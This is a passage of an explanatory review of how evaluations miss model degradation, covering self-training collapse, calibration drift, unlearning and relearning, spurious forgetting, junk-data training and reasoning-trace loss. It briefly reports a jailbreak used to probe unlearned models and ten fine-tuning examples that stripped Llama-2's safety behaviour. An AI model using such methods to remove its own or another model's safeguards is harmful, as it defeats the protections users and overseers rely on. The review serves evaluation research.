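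A second misleading score is perplexity on a model's own output. Liu (2026), in *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language — It Restructures It*, repeatedly trained five models on their own output, up to generation 10. GPT-2's perplexity on its own text fell from 41.2 to 13.1. The text also became more complex by conventional measures, with longer words, more varied vocabulary within 100-word windows, and grammatical trees that were 45 per cent deeper. But question marks fell by 92 per cent, passives by 56 per cent and parentheses by 57 per cent, while connectives such as "however" and "moreover" more than doubled.

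These findings complicate the claim that rare cases disappear first. Liu ranked 17 features of language by structural depth, the number of nested grammatical relations each requires. Across the five models, depth predicted how fast a feature declined better than its initial frequency did (rank correlations of 0.54 and 0.23). In GPT-2, for example, regular past tenses rose by 80 per cent and irregular ones fell by 52 per cent.

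The evidence for depth is suggestive but uneven. In GPT-2 alone the correlation was not statistically significant, and in one of the larger models question marks became more common. Classing "went" as structurally deeper than "walked" is also debatable, though Liu reports that the overall result survives reclassifying it. The software that generated the text also penalised repeated words. Srivastava found that the same penalty at the same strength reversed an entropy trend in a different model, so some of the growing variety may come from the penalty.

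When a test scores a model on its own output, the score improves as that output becomes more predictable to the model. Scoring the model on human text avoids this problem. An evaluator can check whether the model can still ask questions by counting the questions in its output and comparing the count with the original model's.

### Facts that fade before fluency

Text can also stay fluent while its content becomes inaccurate. In *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, for 15 generations on mixtures of Wikipedia text and its own continuations. Generated text made up 25, 50 or 100 per cent of the mixture. They tracked the model's knowledge by asking it 100 questions in each of five subjects, including world religions and US history.

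One study describes a decline in three stages. At first the model keeps its knowledge. It then gives wrong answers in the right form and with high confidence, and finally it stops following instructions and produces gibberish. A model trained only on generated text reached the last stage within a few generations, while one trained on 25 per cent generated text stayed in the first stage much longer before moving to the second.

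One question was about what the Spanish wanted in America, according to a passage about Hernán Cortés. The original model correctly chose "Expanding territories under Spanish control" with a probability of 0.999. By generation 6 of the 25 per cent run, the model chose "Escaping oppression at home" with a probability of 0.936 and added that this was explicitly stated in the text. Checks of fluency, format or confidence would pass that answer, but comparing it with the known correct answer reveals the mistake.

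Keisha and colleagues conclude that traditional quality metrics miss this middle stage, but their measurements only partly support this. Perplexity on real Wikipedia text rose during the decline. The perplexity that looked stable, between generations 5 and 10 of the run with only generated text, was measured on the model's own output. A second model also scored whether each answer followed from the correct one. More worryingly, this score rose late in the same run, when the tested model was writing gibberish, because the gibberish happened to share words with the correct answers.

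The prompt format also affected when the decline appeared. When half the training text was model-generated, accuracy on US history questions collapsed by about generation 6 if the prompt included worked examples, but stayed above chance until about generation 8 if it asked for a short answer. An evaluator using only the short-answer format would have detected the problem about two generations late.

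The exact figures are uncertain. The paper's appendix gives mean accuracies of 0.72, 0.58 and 0.41 for the three ways of asking, but the axis on the graph of the same experiment ends at 0.35. In one table, the original model gets the Cortés question right at the start of two runs and wrong at the start of the third, although all three should start from the same model. With 100 questions per subject, each accuracy score is also uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. The confident wrong answers are real examples, but the boundaries between the stages are much less certain.

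### Confidence that drifts while accuracy holds

Factual accuracy can hold steady while something else goes wrong. Sumit and colleagues had Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, answer 3,000 trivia questions, fine-tuned it on its own answers and repeated this for five rounds, with three random seeds. They tested each version on 600 multiple-choice questions outside the training set. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 57.3 to 56.7 per cent.

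The model's confidence, which is the probability it gives to its chosen answer, did change. A well-calibrated model is right about 80 per cent of the time when its confidence is 80 per cent. The original Qwen model was badly calibrated, with an average confidence of 96.3 per cent. That left little room for confidence to rise, and the usual measure of calibration error went up by only 0.015. To measure the change more clearly, Sumit and colleagues first corrected the original model by dividing the raw scores behind its probabilities by a constant, called a temperature, chosen to make its confidence match its accuracy. With the same temperature, the final model's confidence exceeded its accuracy by 4.9 percentage points.

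Accuracy also fell on the fifth of questions where the model was most confident, from 86.7 to 80.0 per cent. This could matter a good deal to a company that lets a model act alone when confident and refers other cases to staff. The company could detect this drop from outputs alone by sorting answers by confidence and checking the top fifth, but only if it can see the model's probabilities.

Self-training does not have to make a model overconfident. Training raises the log-probability of the answers in the training set, and if the model draws an answer y with probability p(y), the average push on its weights is

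Σ p(y) ∇ log p(y) = Σ ∇p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = ∇1 = 0,

where ∇ is the slope with respect to the weights. The sum is zero because the probabilities always add up to one. This is consistent with the disappearance of rare words. A word's expected share stays the same from one generation to the next, but its actual share wanders at random, and if it reaches zero it stays there.

The standard loop departs from this ideal in two ways. It trains on each answer twice, which pulls the model towards that answer, and it draws only from the likeliest words that together make up 95 per cent of the probability. The software therefore always picks the likeliest word when its probability is at least 0.95. The likeliest word reached that threshold at 73 per cent of steps in the original model and 90 per cent in the final one. Over four rounds, the model's entropy on its own answers fell by 60 per cent. When Sumit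 and colleagues removed both departures, entropy stayed flat, though they ran this version with only one seed.

Some of these changes are easy to repair. The researchers could choose a new temperature for each round without using any correct answers, by matching the model's entropy to that of the corrected original. This worked very well for a version trained on equal parts of its own answers and reference answers, which is the standard defence against collapse. That version had become underconfident by 19 points, and changing the temperature cut its calibration error from 0.192 to 0.074. An evaluator who saw only the error of 0.192 might have wrongly judged the model to be beyond repair.

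The standard self-trained model was less badly calibrated, but rescaling helped it less. Its calibration error was 0.074 at the start, 0.090 after training with the old temperature, and 0.089 with a temperature refitted using correct answers. Sumit and colleagues note that rescaling cannot in general fix a model that is most confident when it is wrong. Rescaling without correct answers also worked on a larger Qwen model with 8 billion parameters, but the comparison of training methods used only the small model. Accuracy never fell appreciably in any run, so the results do not show that bad calibration warns of a later loss of knowledge, which was the hypothesis Sumit and colleagues set out to test.

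### The claim of a silent collapse

The silent collapse hypothesis, proposed in May 2026, goes further than these findings. The hypothesis is that a model trained on its own output narrows for several generations while its loss, perplexity and accuracy look stable or even improve, and that these scores often do not show the damage before it becomes irreversible. If this is true, such a model would be an example of the most troublesome case, in which a model scores well but no permitted repair can restore it.

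The main experiment used a small language model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple short stories. Generation 0 learned from the original stories. The planned share of generated text then rose to 25, 50 and 75 per cent in the next three generations, and to 100 per cent from generation 4 onwards. At each generation the experimenter measured perplexity and three possible warning signs: predictive entropy averaged over 2,000 fixed prompts, how far the activations in the last hidden layer moved between generations, and the share of rare words. Across five seeds, the entropy alarm was triggered at a median of generation 4 and visible collapse came at a median of generation 6, which gives two generations' warning.

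That lead is weaker evidence of an early warning than it appears. Generation 4 was also the first to train entirely on generated text, so the training schedule may explain the timing as much as the model does. The length of the lead also depends on how far entropy must fall to count as a warning and how high perplexity must rise to count as collapse. The software that generated the stories was set to favour likely words, which tends to lower entropy. In Srivastava's runs with unrestricted sampling, entropy rose as the model got worse, so a warning based on falling entropy would not have triggered.

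The best evidence that a model can get worse in one respect while its score improves comes from a run with GPT-2, in which perplexity improved from 30.9 to 23.0 while entropy fell from 3.48 to 2.64. Successful learning can produce the same pattern, since a model that predicts better usually has reason to be more certain. In a well-calibrated model, however, average entropy should roughly equal average loss on the same kind of text. The loss, which is the natural logarithm of perplexity, fell only from 3.43 to 3.14. If the entropies are in the same units, as the close match at the start suggests, the model went from well calibrated to overconfident by about half a unit.

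However, the alarm did not sound until generation 4, when entropy had fallen half-way. By then perplexity had more than doubled from its best value, to 50.1, so an alarm triggered by a doubling of perplexity would have sounded just as early. A run with 10 per cent real data also set off the entropy alarm but never collapsed, so a developer who acted on the alarm would have intervened unnecessarily.

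The study concludes that the usual scores cannot establish a model's health and that monitoring needs information about the model's path through training. But its main warning sign, a checkpoint's entropy compared with the original model's, is computed from output probabilities, so it is also a behavioural evaluation. The experiment therefore shows that one output score can change before another. This is useful, but much weaker than showing a limit on behavioural tests in general.

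The experimenter also built a regulator that cuts the share of generated text as entropy falls. The regulator prevented the collapse, but so did a fixed share of 27 per cent, chosen afterwards to match the regulator's average, and the fixed share ended with slightly better perplexity. The experimenter argues that nobody would know the right share in advance, and that a regulator could adapt if conditions changed. The TinyStories comparison kept conditions constant, so it did not test whether the regulator can adapt.

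### Could the collapsed models recover?

The TinyStories study included a recovery trial. The experimenter took checkpoints from generations 2, 4, 6 and 8 of one run and fine-tuned each on generated text mixed with 0.5, 2 or 10 per cent real text, for 400, 800 or 1,600 steps. The study reports that the checkpoints became progressively less recoverable, with later ones needing substantially more real data.

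Later checkpoints were not consistently harder to repair. Under the weak repair, generation 4 reached a perplexity of 57.3 and generation 2 only 63.9, so the checkpoint that had been through more damaging training recovered better. The strong repair brought all four checkpoints to between about 37 and 41. With a target perplexity of 45 and a budget that covers the strong repair, every checkpoint tested was recoverable, including the one from two generations after the typical collapse. With a target of 60 and only the weak repair allowed, generation 4 was recoverable and generation 2 was not. The opposite result, which progressive damage would predict, does not occur under the weak repair at any target.

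All four checkpoints came from a single seed, so the odd ordering could be chance, and repair may still get harder on average. But the trial does not show an irrecoverable state.

Srivastava's results with GPT-2 were less encouraging. In five-seed trials branched from saved checkpoints, adding human text late never restored the model's initial quality. Those models are irrecoverable if recovery means full restoration and the only repair available is the amount of human text supplied in the trials. Srivastava cautions that the trials do not establish when a developer should intervene.

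Neither experiment compares checkpoints matched on perplexity, the comparison that matters most for behavioural evaluation. The TinyStories trial compared successive generations of one run, so differences in recovery could simply reflect differences in perplexity.

Outside self-training, *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) comes closer to such a test. Its experimenters sorted 114 checkpoints into six groups with similar training loss and similar overall size of weights. They continued training each checkpoint six times, three of them with a brief burst of weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights. The runs with and without the burst shared the same random numbers, so that they differed only in the burst. The experimenters then compared two sources of variation in the response, differences between checkpoints (σ²_checkpoint)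 and differences between repeated runs from the same checkpoint (σ²_continuation):

ρ = σ²_checkpoint / (σ²_checkpoint + σ²_continuation) = 0.934.

About 93 per cent of this variation lay between checkpoints, and the other 7 per cent came from chance in the continued training. Models with similar losses can therefore respond differently to the same treatment, and these differences are reproducible. It is still unknown whether they extend to recovery, because the experiment measured the response over a short stretch of training and the treatment, a burst of weight decay, is not a repair.

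## Experiments on lost abilities: which losses further training can undo

The self-training experiments did not try to repair models with equal scores. Research on machine unlearning comes close to doing this, although the scores are very low. Unlearning means altering a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data, such as someone's private details or a copyrighted book. Researchers usually judge the result by a low score on that material, and some then check whether a little further training brings the score back. This check is useful both to someone with a privacy complaint, who wants the loss to be permanent, and to a developer who has damaged a model by accident and wants to reverse the loss.

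### How the unlearning experiments work

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, damaged seven open language models with 3 to 14 billion weights, then tried to restore them. For each model they chose data it should lose (the forget set) and data it should keep (the retain set). In most runs the forget set was scientific abstracts and computer code. A harder version used mathematics problems.

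They tried ten unlearning methods. The bluntest is gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse, changing the weights so that the model predicts the forget set worse. Random labelling trains the model to predict random tokens instead of the correct ones. Negative preference optimisation penalises the model for assigning high probability to text in the forget set, and usually did less harm. The researchers varied the damage by changing the learning rate (how far the weights move at each training step) from 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 6 × 10⁻⁵, and the number of successive deletion requests from 1 to 100.

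The repair, called relearning, was a brief round of fine-tuning. Its budget was an amount of data equal to the forget set, and the data came from the forget set itself, from the retain set or from unrelated text. If E(θ, T) is the score of a model with weights θ on test T, and θ₀, θᵤ and θᵣ are the weights at the start, after unlearning and after relearning, then two differences describe what happened:

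drop after unlearning: Δᵤ(T) = E(θ₀, T) − E(θᵤ, T)

drop that remains after relearning: Δᵣ(T) = E(θ₀, T) − E(θᵣ, T)

Forgetting is catastrophic if the first drop is large on both the forget set and the retain set. It is reversible if the second drop, on the forget set, is close to zero. These two distinctions give four regimes.

| | Retained abilities survive | Retained abilities collapse too |
|---|---|---|
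| **Relearning restores the forget-set score** | Reversible, non-catastrophic | Reversible, catastrophic |
| **Relearning fails to restore it** | Irreversible, non-catastrophic | Irreversible, catastrophic |

In one run of gradient ascent on Yi-6B, a model from the Chinese company 01.AI, accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9 to 9.1 per cent, then recovered to 80.0. It was 69.8 points below its starting level after the fall and 1.1 points above it after the recovery. Accuracy on the retain set also fell, from 65.5 to 6.2 per cent, so this was a reversible catastrophe. The definitions give no thresholds for "large" or "close to zero", so it is unclear how to classify partial recoveries.

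### Equal scores before the repair, different scores after it

Two runs of random labelling on Yi-6B show how little one can learn from a failing score. Both runs handled 100 deletion requests, one at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ (mild) and the other at 3 × 10⁻⁵ (harsh). Relearning used the forget sets from all 100 requests.

| Test | Original | Mild, before repair | Harsh, before repair | Mild, after repair | Harsh, after repair |
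|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget-set accuracy (%) | 78.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 80.8 | 4.3 |
| Retain-set accuracy (%) | 65.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 65.3 | 2.8 |
| Common-sense questions (%) | 73.1 | 19.1 | 20.9 | 71.8 | 19.7 |
| School mathematics (%) | 39.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 39.2 | 0.0 |
| Forget-set perplexity | 3.8 | 57,035 | 63,792 | 3.6 | 4,056 |

The common-sense questions have five options, so both damaged models were guessing. Yi-6B has a vocabulary of 64,000 tokens, and a model that treated them all as equally likely would have a perplexity near 64,000. Anyone who saw only these scores would have concluded that neither model could be recovered, and would have been wrong about one of them.

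Gradient ascent produced an even closer match in Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Accuracy fell to 0.0 per cent on both the forget set and the retain set at learning rates of 5 × 10⁻⁶ and 6 × 10⁻⁵. After relearning, the model trained at the lower rate scored 77.2 per cent on the forget set and 60.5 per cent on the retain set, while the model trained at the higher rate scored 0.2 and 0.4 per cent.

Xu and colleagues took a version of Yi-6B that scored zero on the forget set and tried paraphrased prompts, a jailbreak (a prompt meant to get round a model's restrictions), five worked examples from the forget set, and storing the weights at lower precision. Accuracy never rose above 0.03 per cent with any of these, but relearning raised it to 78.2 per cent. An evaluator who could only write prompts would have concluded that the ability was gone.

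The loss can also be narrow. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, made image classifiers forget one of ten classes of picture. Two unlearning methods, SSD and Amnesiac, both left accuracy on the forgotten class at 0.00 per cent. Accuracy on the other classes was 97.4 per cent with SSD and 97.9 per cent with Amnesiac. A privacy test, which uses a model's outputs to infer which pictures were in its training data, gave 4.9 and 4.2 per cent respectively. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on five pictures of the forgotten class. The SSD models regained 90 per cent accuracy on that class in all three runs, while the Amnesiac models did so in none of their three.

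In the terms used for the theory, such pairs show that these scores do not identify recoverability, but they don't rule out other behavioural tests that could. Two models that both score zero may still differ in the probabilities they give to wrong answers, and a test that used the whole pattern of probabilities might separate them. The pairs also don't show how often accidental damage produces similar cases, because researchers made these models by pushing unlearning to extremes.

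### Recovery or fresh learning?

A score that returns after fine-tuning might mean that the ability had survived, or that the model learned it again from the repair data. This ambiguity affects Xu and colleagues' main results, because they often retrained models on the same forget set they then tested. Some of their other results are stronger evidence that the ability had survived. The mildly damaged Yi-6B regained its school mathematics after fine-tuning on abstracts and code, which are unlikely to have taught it arithmetic from scratch. In another run, fine-tuning on unrelated text alone raised forget-set accuracy from zero to 65.7 per cent.

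In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment that separates the two explanations. They invented biographies for 200,000 people, with facts such as birthday, university and employer, and trained a new model on 100,000 of them. They then taught it to answer questions about those people. Finally, they trained it on questions about 20,000 people it had never encountered. Within 150 steps of this last training, accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100 to about 10 per cent.

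To see how much knowledge remained, Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned saved checkpoints on half of the original questions and tested them on the other half. The two halves did not overlap, so a model that had lost the tested facts could not have relearned them from the fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, accuracy was nearly 100 per cent for the checkpoint from step 150 and 96 per cent for the one from the end of training. They call this spurious forgetting, meaning that the model keeps the knowledge but stops applying it to the task. The remaining 4 per cent may be real loss.

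They report a similar result for safety training. Ten examples designed to make Llama-2-7B-Chat absolutely obedient cut its safety score from 100 per cent to zero, and ten examples of refusals brought it back to about 99. This evidence is weaker because the score counts how often the model resists harmful requests, so a model that had learned to refuse everything would also score well.

As a baseline, Yong and colleagues trained ten classifiers from scratch without the class to be forgotten, then put them through the same relearning. Seven reached 90 per cent accuracy on that class, after 44 to 48 passes through the data, so recovery alone doesn't prove that anything survived unlearning. The SSD models took only 25 to 35 passes and kept more of their accuracy on the other classes, which suggests that they had retained some of what they had learned about the class. The Amnesiac models did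 worse than the baseline classifiers. With three runs that could be chance, but it is what one would expect if unlearning had also reduced their capacity to learn.

### Why a small change can ruin a score

A toy model illustrates how two failures with the same test score can differ. Suppose a network reduces each question to one internal number h, which is 1 if the correct answer is "yes" and −1 if it is "no". The last layer gives "yes" a score of h, "no" a score of −h and a filler word a score of b, and the model outputs the word with the highest score. When b = 0, it answers every question correctly.

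If training raises b to 5, the model outputs the filler word every time and its accuracy is zero. Setting b back to 0 repairs it completely, because h still carries the answer. If training instead leaves b at 0.1 but makes h equal to 0 for every question, the model again outputs only the filler word and scores zero. This time no change to the last layer can help, because its input is now the same for both kinds of question. Repairing the model requires retraining the earlier part of the network.

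In this example, an evaluator who can see probabilities has an advantage. With b = 5, the model still ranks "yes" above "no" when "yes" is right, whereas with h = 0 it gives both answers the same probability whatever the question.

Xu and colleagues explain their results in a similar way. A small change to the final layers can alter the output probabilities enough to ruin accuracy while leaving the features computed earlier intact. Larger changes spread over many layers also compound. If each of 32 layers multiplies a signal by 1.01 instead of 1, the result is 1.37 times its correct size, close to the 1.32 given by adding the separate errors. If each multiplies it by 1.1, the result is 21 times its correct size, while addition gives 4.2. This compounding explains why harsh unlearning distorts a network so much, but it does not prove that further training cannot undo the distortion.

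Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) give direct evidence, in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, that a model's behaviour changes before its internal features do. They trained small language models on sequences generated by an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only some of its rules. In one set-up, which kept half the rules, the share of generated structure that used deleted rules soon fell from about one half to nearly zero. Internally, the models continued to represent a deleted expression and its permitted synonym as equivalent for orders of magnitude more training steps than the change in output took.

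The two processes also respond differently to the learning rate η. Training pushes the model's behaviour in a consistent direction, so after t steps it has moved roughly ηt, and covering a distance d takes about d/η steps. The slow internal drift comes from noise in the updates. Random steps of size η partly cancel, so the typical distance after t steps is only η√t, and covering d takes about (d/η)² steps. Doubling the learning rate therefore halves the time to the loss of behaviour but quarters the time to the loss of features, and the measured times fit both rules.

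If the same scaling held for the Llama model described above, the twelvefold increase in learning rate would have caused the internal drift 144 times sooner. That might be why the harsher run was so much harder to repair, but nobody has tested the scaling on that kind of unlearning.

In one behavioural test from the grammar experiment, the researchers placed deleted rules in the earlier part of a sequence and asked the model to predict a permitted continuation. The model did this almost as well as possible long after it had stopped producing the deleted rules itself. Its performance worsened at about the time the internal features changed. A model that fails to produce something may therefore still pass a test of understanding it, and an evaluator can run both tests without examining the model's internals.

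Other findings complicate the idea that shallow damage is near the output. Zheng and colleagues traced spurious forgetting largely to the bottom layers, nearest the input. When they froze those layers during training on the new task, accuracy on old questions ended at 44 per cent, compared with 11 per cent without freezing and at most 22 per cent with the other techniques they tried.

Yang (2026), in *Less Loss, Fixed Weights*, tested the simplest output repair on 14 pairs of original and further-trained language models. The repair added a fixed bonus or penalty to each token's score, like resetting b in the toy model. It recovered less than 10 per cent of the loss in predicting ordinary web text. Rescaling all the scores as well raised the best result to 36 per cent. However, the same treatment recovered 29 per cent in a simulation with random damage, so even the 36 per cent figure is poor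 evidence of a fault confined to the output. Models further trained on mathematics had lost the most and recovered almost nothing.

### Predicting recovery before trying it

If scores cannot separate repairable from unrepairable models, some internal measurement might. Xu and colleagues propose the mean PCA distance, named after principal component analysis, a standard method of finding the directions in which data vary most. An evaluator would compute it as follows:

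1. Feed the same inputs to the original and the damaged model, and record the activations in each layer.
2. In each layer, find the two directions along which the original model's activations vary most.
3. Average each model's activations and plot the two averages as points on the plane formed by those directions.
4. Measure the distance between the points, and take the mean over all layers.

If the points for a network's three layers move by (3, 4), (0, 0) and (6, 8), the distances are 5, 0 and 10, so the mean PCA distance is 5. The measure does not detect movement outside the two PCA directions, or scrambling that leaves the averages unchanged.

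For gradient ascent on Yi-6B, the distance measured before relearning did separate the outcomes. Over four random seeds at the harsh learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, it averaged 133 (95 per cent interval 60 to 206), and forget-set accuracy after relearning was only 2.1 per cent. At 5 × 10⁻⁶, the distance averaged 11.5 (interval 2 to 21), and accuracy returned to 80.0 per cent. The separation is less clear across a wider selection of the paper's results. All of these runs involved 100 deletion requests and relearning on the forget set.

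| Model and method | Learning rate | Forget-set accuracy before relearning (%) | Distance before relearning | Forget-set accuracy after relearning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, gradient ascent | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0 | 2.6 | 77.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, gradient ascent | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0 | 33.9 | 0.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, negative preference optimisation | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 20.6 | 1.3 | 43.6 |
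| Yi-6B, gradient ascent | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0 | 31.7 | 79.2 |
| Yi-6B, gradient ascent | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.1 | 133.2 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, gradient ascent | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 48.4 | 40.4 | 77.0 |
| Qwen3-14B, gradient ascent | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.3 | 77.5 | 4.5 |

No single cut-off works for all three models. A limit of 20 works for gradient ascent on Llama but would wrongly rule out recovery for Yi and Qwen models that did recover. Raising it to 50 fixes this for Yi and Qwen, but the Llama model that stayed at 0.2 per cent would then count as recoverable. Even among the Llama models, the one damaged by negative preference optimisation had moved less than the one mildly damaged by gradient ascent, yet recovered much less.

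Xu and colleagues never set a numerical threshold, so they could not test one on models not used to find it. They say that precise thresholds are hard to define because they depend on the unlearning method and the task. Within each gradient-ascent series, the learning rate alone separates the failures from the recoveries as well as the distance does. The distance could still help someone who doesn't know how a model was damaged, if they have the original to compare it with.

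*Real-Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Wang, 2025) reports a detector that distinguishes spurious from true forgetting with 86 to 91 per cent accuracy. It combines the similarity of internal features with a measure of how many output tokens in a row still fit the task. However, Wang created the "spurious" cases by freezing the bottom layers during training and the "true" ones by training for much longer with little old data, so the detector may only have learned to recognise two training recipes. The "true" cases also recovered, though they took 115 to 168 seconds, compared with 9 to 13 for the "spurious" ones. Some of the timings are hard to believe, because a model with 32 billion weights reportedly recovered faster than one with 1.7 billion, although each training step on the larger model takes far more computing.

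### How much "irreversible" depends on the repair

Xu and colleagues took a single version of Yi-6B that had zero accuracy on the forget set and trained it further on different kinds and amounts of data.

| Amount of data, relative to the forget set | Forget set | Retain set | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 30% | 75.8 | 11.2 | 6.5 |
| 60% | 77.1 | 45.2 | 38.8 |
| 100% | 79.2 | 75.9 | 65.7 |

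The figures are forget-set accuracy in per cent, against 78.9 for the original model. The model looks irrecoverable after training on a small amount of unrelated text, but with the full amount it regains most of its accuracy, which is still rising steeply when the experiment ends. A developer who gave up after trying a tenth of the data would have discarded a repairable model.

The collapsed models may be different, since even training on the full forget set raised their accuracy by only a few points. But the researchers did not try ten or a hundred times as much data, so "irreversible" here means that the models could not recover with an amount of data up to the size of the forget set.

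The relearning procedure may also explain some of the failures to recover. In some harsh runs, relearning made the model worse. One version of Yi-6B, unlearned with gradient ascent plus ordinary training on the retain set, scored 37.8 per cent on school mathematics after six deletion requests at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵. After relearning, it scored 7.3 per cent, and its forget-set accuracy had fallen from 77.0 to 61.6 per cent. The paper lists its relearned models under the learning rates used for unlearning, which suggests that relearning reused the same rates. If so, relearning at a lower rate might restore some of the models classed as irreversible.

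The rarest result also depended on the choice of data. Xu and colleagues found what they call "seemingly irreversible", non-catastrophic forgetting when they confined unlearning to the most influential weights. In one run, forget-set accuracy fell from 78.9 to 27.8 per cent and relearning raised it only to 31.5, while retain-set accuracy was 53.5 against an original 65.5. Relearning in that run used only unrelated text, whereas in their main experiments as little as a tenth of the forget set had been enough to restore performance. Using unrelated text is a reasonable way to test what an attacker without the forget set could recover, but a developer trying to repair a model would normally use the best data available.

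Konduru (2026), in *On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation*, applies a much stricter standard. Under this definition, a change is structurally irreversible if no general procedure can return the model to its exact original behaviour without a saved copy of the weights or retraining. Konduru measures success with a recoverability factor,

RF = 1 − D(original, restored) / D(original, altered),

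where D is the divergence between two models' output probabilities. A factor of 1 means exact return, and 0 means no improvement. A repair that cut the divergence from 10 to 0.1 would score 0.99, which most users would find acceptable, but it would fail a requirement of exact return. So would the Yi-6B model that came back to 80.0 per cent from an original 78.9.

When the experiments altered the weights of two small Qwen models directly, the factor was 0 every time. It was 1 when they used removable add-on weights, like those of LoRA. Both results follow from the set-up. The "reset" after direct changes restored nothing, so the divergence stayed the same and the factor had to be 0, whereas removing the add-on left the original model. The study's case for keeping changes in a separate component is sensible, but its experiments did not test how well fine-tuning could repair altered weights.

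### Repair after training on junk

Unlearning damages a model deliberately, but Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, studied damage that could more easily happen by accident. They continued training four language models on posts from Twitter/X. In the main version, the junk data were short, very popular posts and the control data were long posts that nobody had liked, shared or answered, with about 1.2 million tokens of each. Every model then received the same brief training in following instructions.

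Llama3 8B Instruct declined more as the share of junk in its training data rose. To repair the version trained only on junk, the researchers tried training it on up to 50,000 instruction examples, which contained 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk. They also tried up to 2.4 million tokens of ordinary web text followed by instruction training. The instruction examples alone helped more. The figures below for the best repair are calculated from the gaps the researchers report.

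| Test | Original | After control posts | After junk | After best repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions with step-by-step reasoning (%) | 77.2 | 72.1 | 57.2 | about 60 |
| Finding and using information in long texts (%) | 93.9 | 89.7 | 71.0 | about 85 |
| Risk score on harmful requests (lower is better) | 61.4 | 68.0 | 88.8 | about 79 |

The repair recovered about 60 per cent of the loss on long texts, just over a third of the loss in safety and about 14 per cent of the loss in reasoning. Xing and colleagues conclude that the damage is "deeply internalized". However, part of it came from further training on posts of any kind, since the control model also fell below the original. The remaining gap in reasoning is about 17 points when measured against the original model and 12 when measured against the control. The repair data may also account for some of this gap. Training a healthy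 model on the same 50,000 examples would show whether they lower its reasoning score too.

Much of the junk-trained model's decline in reasoning came from answering without reasoning first, which it did in more than 70 per cent of its failures. Asking it to criticise and redo its own answers led to more errors. After six rounds of criticism from a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, it skipped its reasoning about as rarely as the original model did. That is consistent with the model having stopped using an ability it still had, but GPT-4o-mini also supplied logic and facts, so the test can't show how much of the ability remained.

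Training on the instruction examples is enough to bring the junk-trained model back to 80 per cent on long texts. None of the repairs tried restored the original 94 per cent, though the largest used only a few million tokens and long-text performance was the ability that responded best to repair.

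## Experiments in which scores held up while something else declined

Most of the unlearned models failed their tests so badly that they were obviously damaged. A damaged model poses a greater risk to users when its usual score has stayed level or risen. In some experiments with such models, another test of the same outputs would have revealed the loss, but in others no difference appeared until someone trained the models further.

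### High marks for a constant answer

Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions and the right answer to 80 of them is "yes". A model that always answers "yes" gets 80 per cent accuracy without reading a single question. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each kind of question, gives it

(80/80 + 0/20) / 2 = 50 per cent,

the same as guessing. A model that gets 75 per cent of each kind right scores 75 per cent on both measures. If it then broke and began to answer "yes" every time, its ordinary accuracy would rise from 75 to 80 per cent.

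Malik, Devan and Mehra (2026), in *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models*, compressed Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, by restricting most of its weights to three possible values. The original and compressed models both scored 62.7 per cent on a set of yes-or-no reading questions, 69.7 per cent on judging whether two sentences mean the same, and 65.7 per cent on judging whether a sentence is grammatical. But on each test the compressed model gave the same answer to every item, so its scores didn't measure its abilities. The original's scores also equal what a constant answer would earn, so they probably didn't measure its abilities either.

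A constant answer can also make a model look worse than it is. When Malik and colleagues asked the compressed model to answer a four-option knowledge test by letter, it chose "A" for 98.6 per cent of the 14,042 questions and scored 23 per cent. Because it nearly always chose "A", this score is a poor measure of its knowledge. To test for knowledge more directly, they trained a simple classifier to read the answers from the model's internal activations. The classifier was right 26 per cent of the time for the compressed model and 44 per cent for the original, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The compressed model had therefore probably lost much of the knowledge, although a simple classifier could miss knowledge stored in a more complicated form.

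Balanced accuracy, or a simple count of how often the model gives each answer, would detect these faults. Neither shows whether training can repair the model. On a test of whether film reviews are positive, fine-tuning raised the compressed model's accuracy from 62 to 90 per cent, about 96 per cent of the accuracy the original model reached after the same training.

### Right answers without the reasoning

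Some language models write out their intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned four such models, with 7 to 8 billion weights each, on chemistry questions. The example answers in the training data included explanations but no separate traces. Every 100 training steps, the researchers measured accuracy and the share of responses with a complete, non-empty trace.

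In two of the models, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, that share fell to zero on new chemistry questions while accuracy rose to between 50 and 57 per cent. Anyone who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that the fine-tuning had worked.

On school mathematics, which was not part of the fine-tuning, the loss of traces seems to have affected the answers too. After fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B answered 80 per cent of questions correctly, and 60 per cent of its responses had a valid trace. Responses with a valid trace were right 98 per cent of the time. These figures imply that only about 53 per cent of the other responses were right ((80 − 0.60 × 98) / 0.40). The model could apparently still do the mathematics when it wrote out its reasoning, though it may also have skipped the reasoning more often on harder questions.

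A short program can check whether a trace is present, so this decline is easy to detect from outputs. The loss matters to a company whose staff read the traces to look for mistakes, but a company that only needs chemistry answers may be better off than before. Twist and colleagues caution that even a well-formed trace may be wrong or may not influence the answer.

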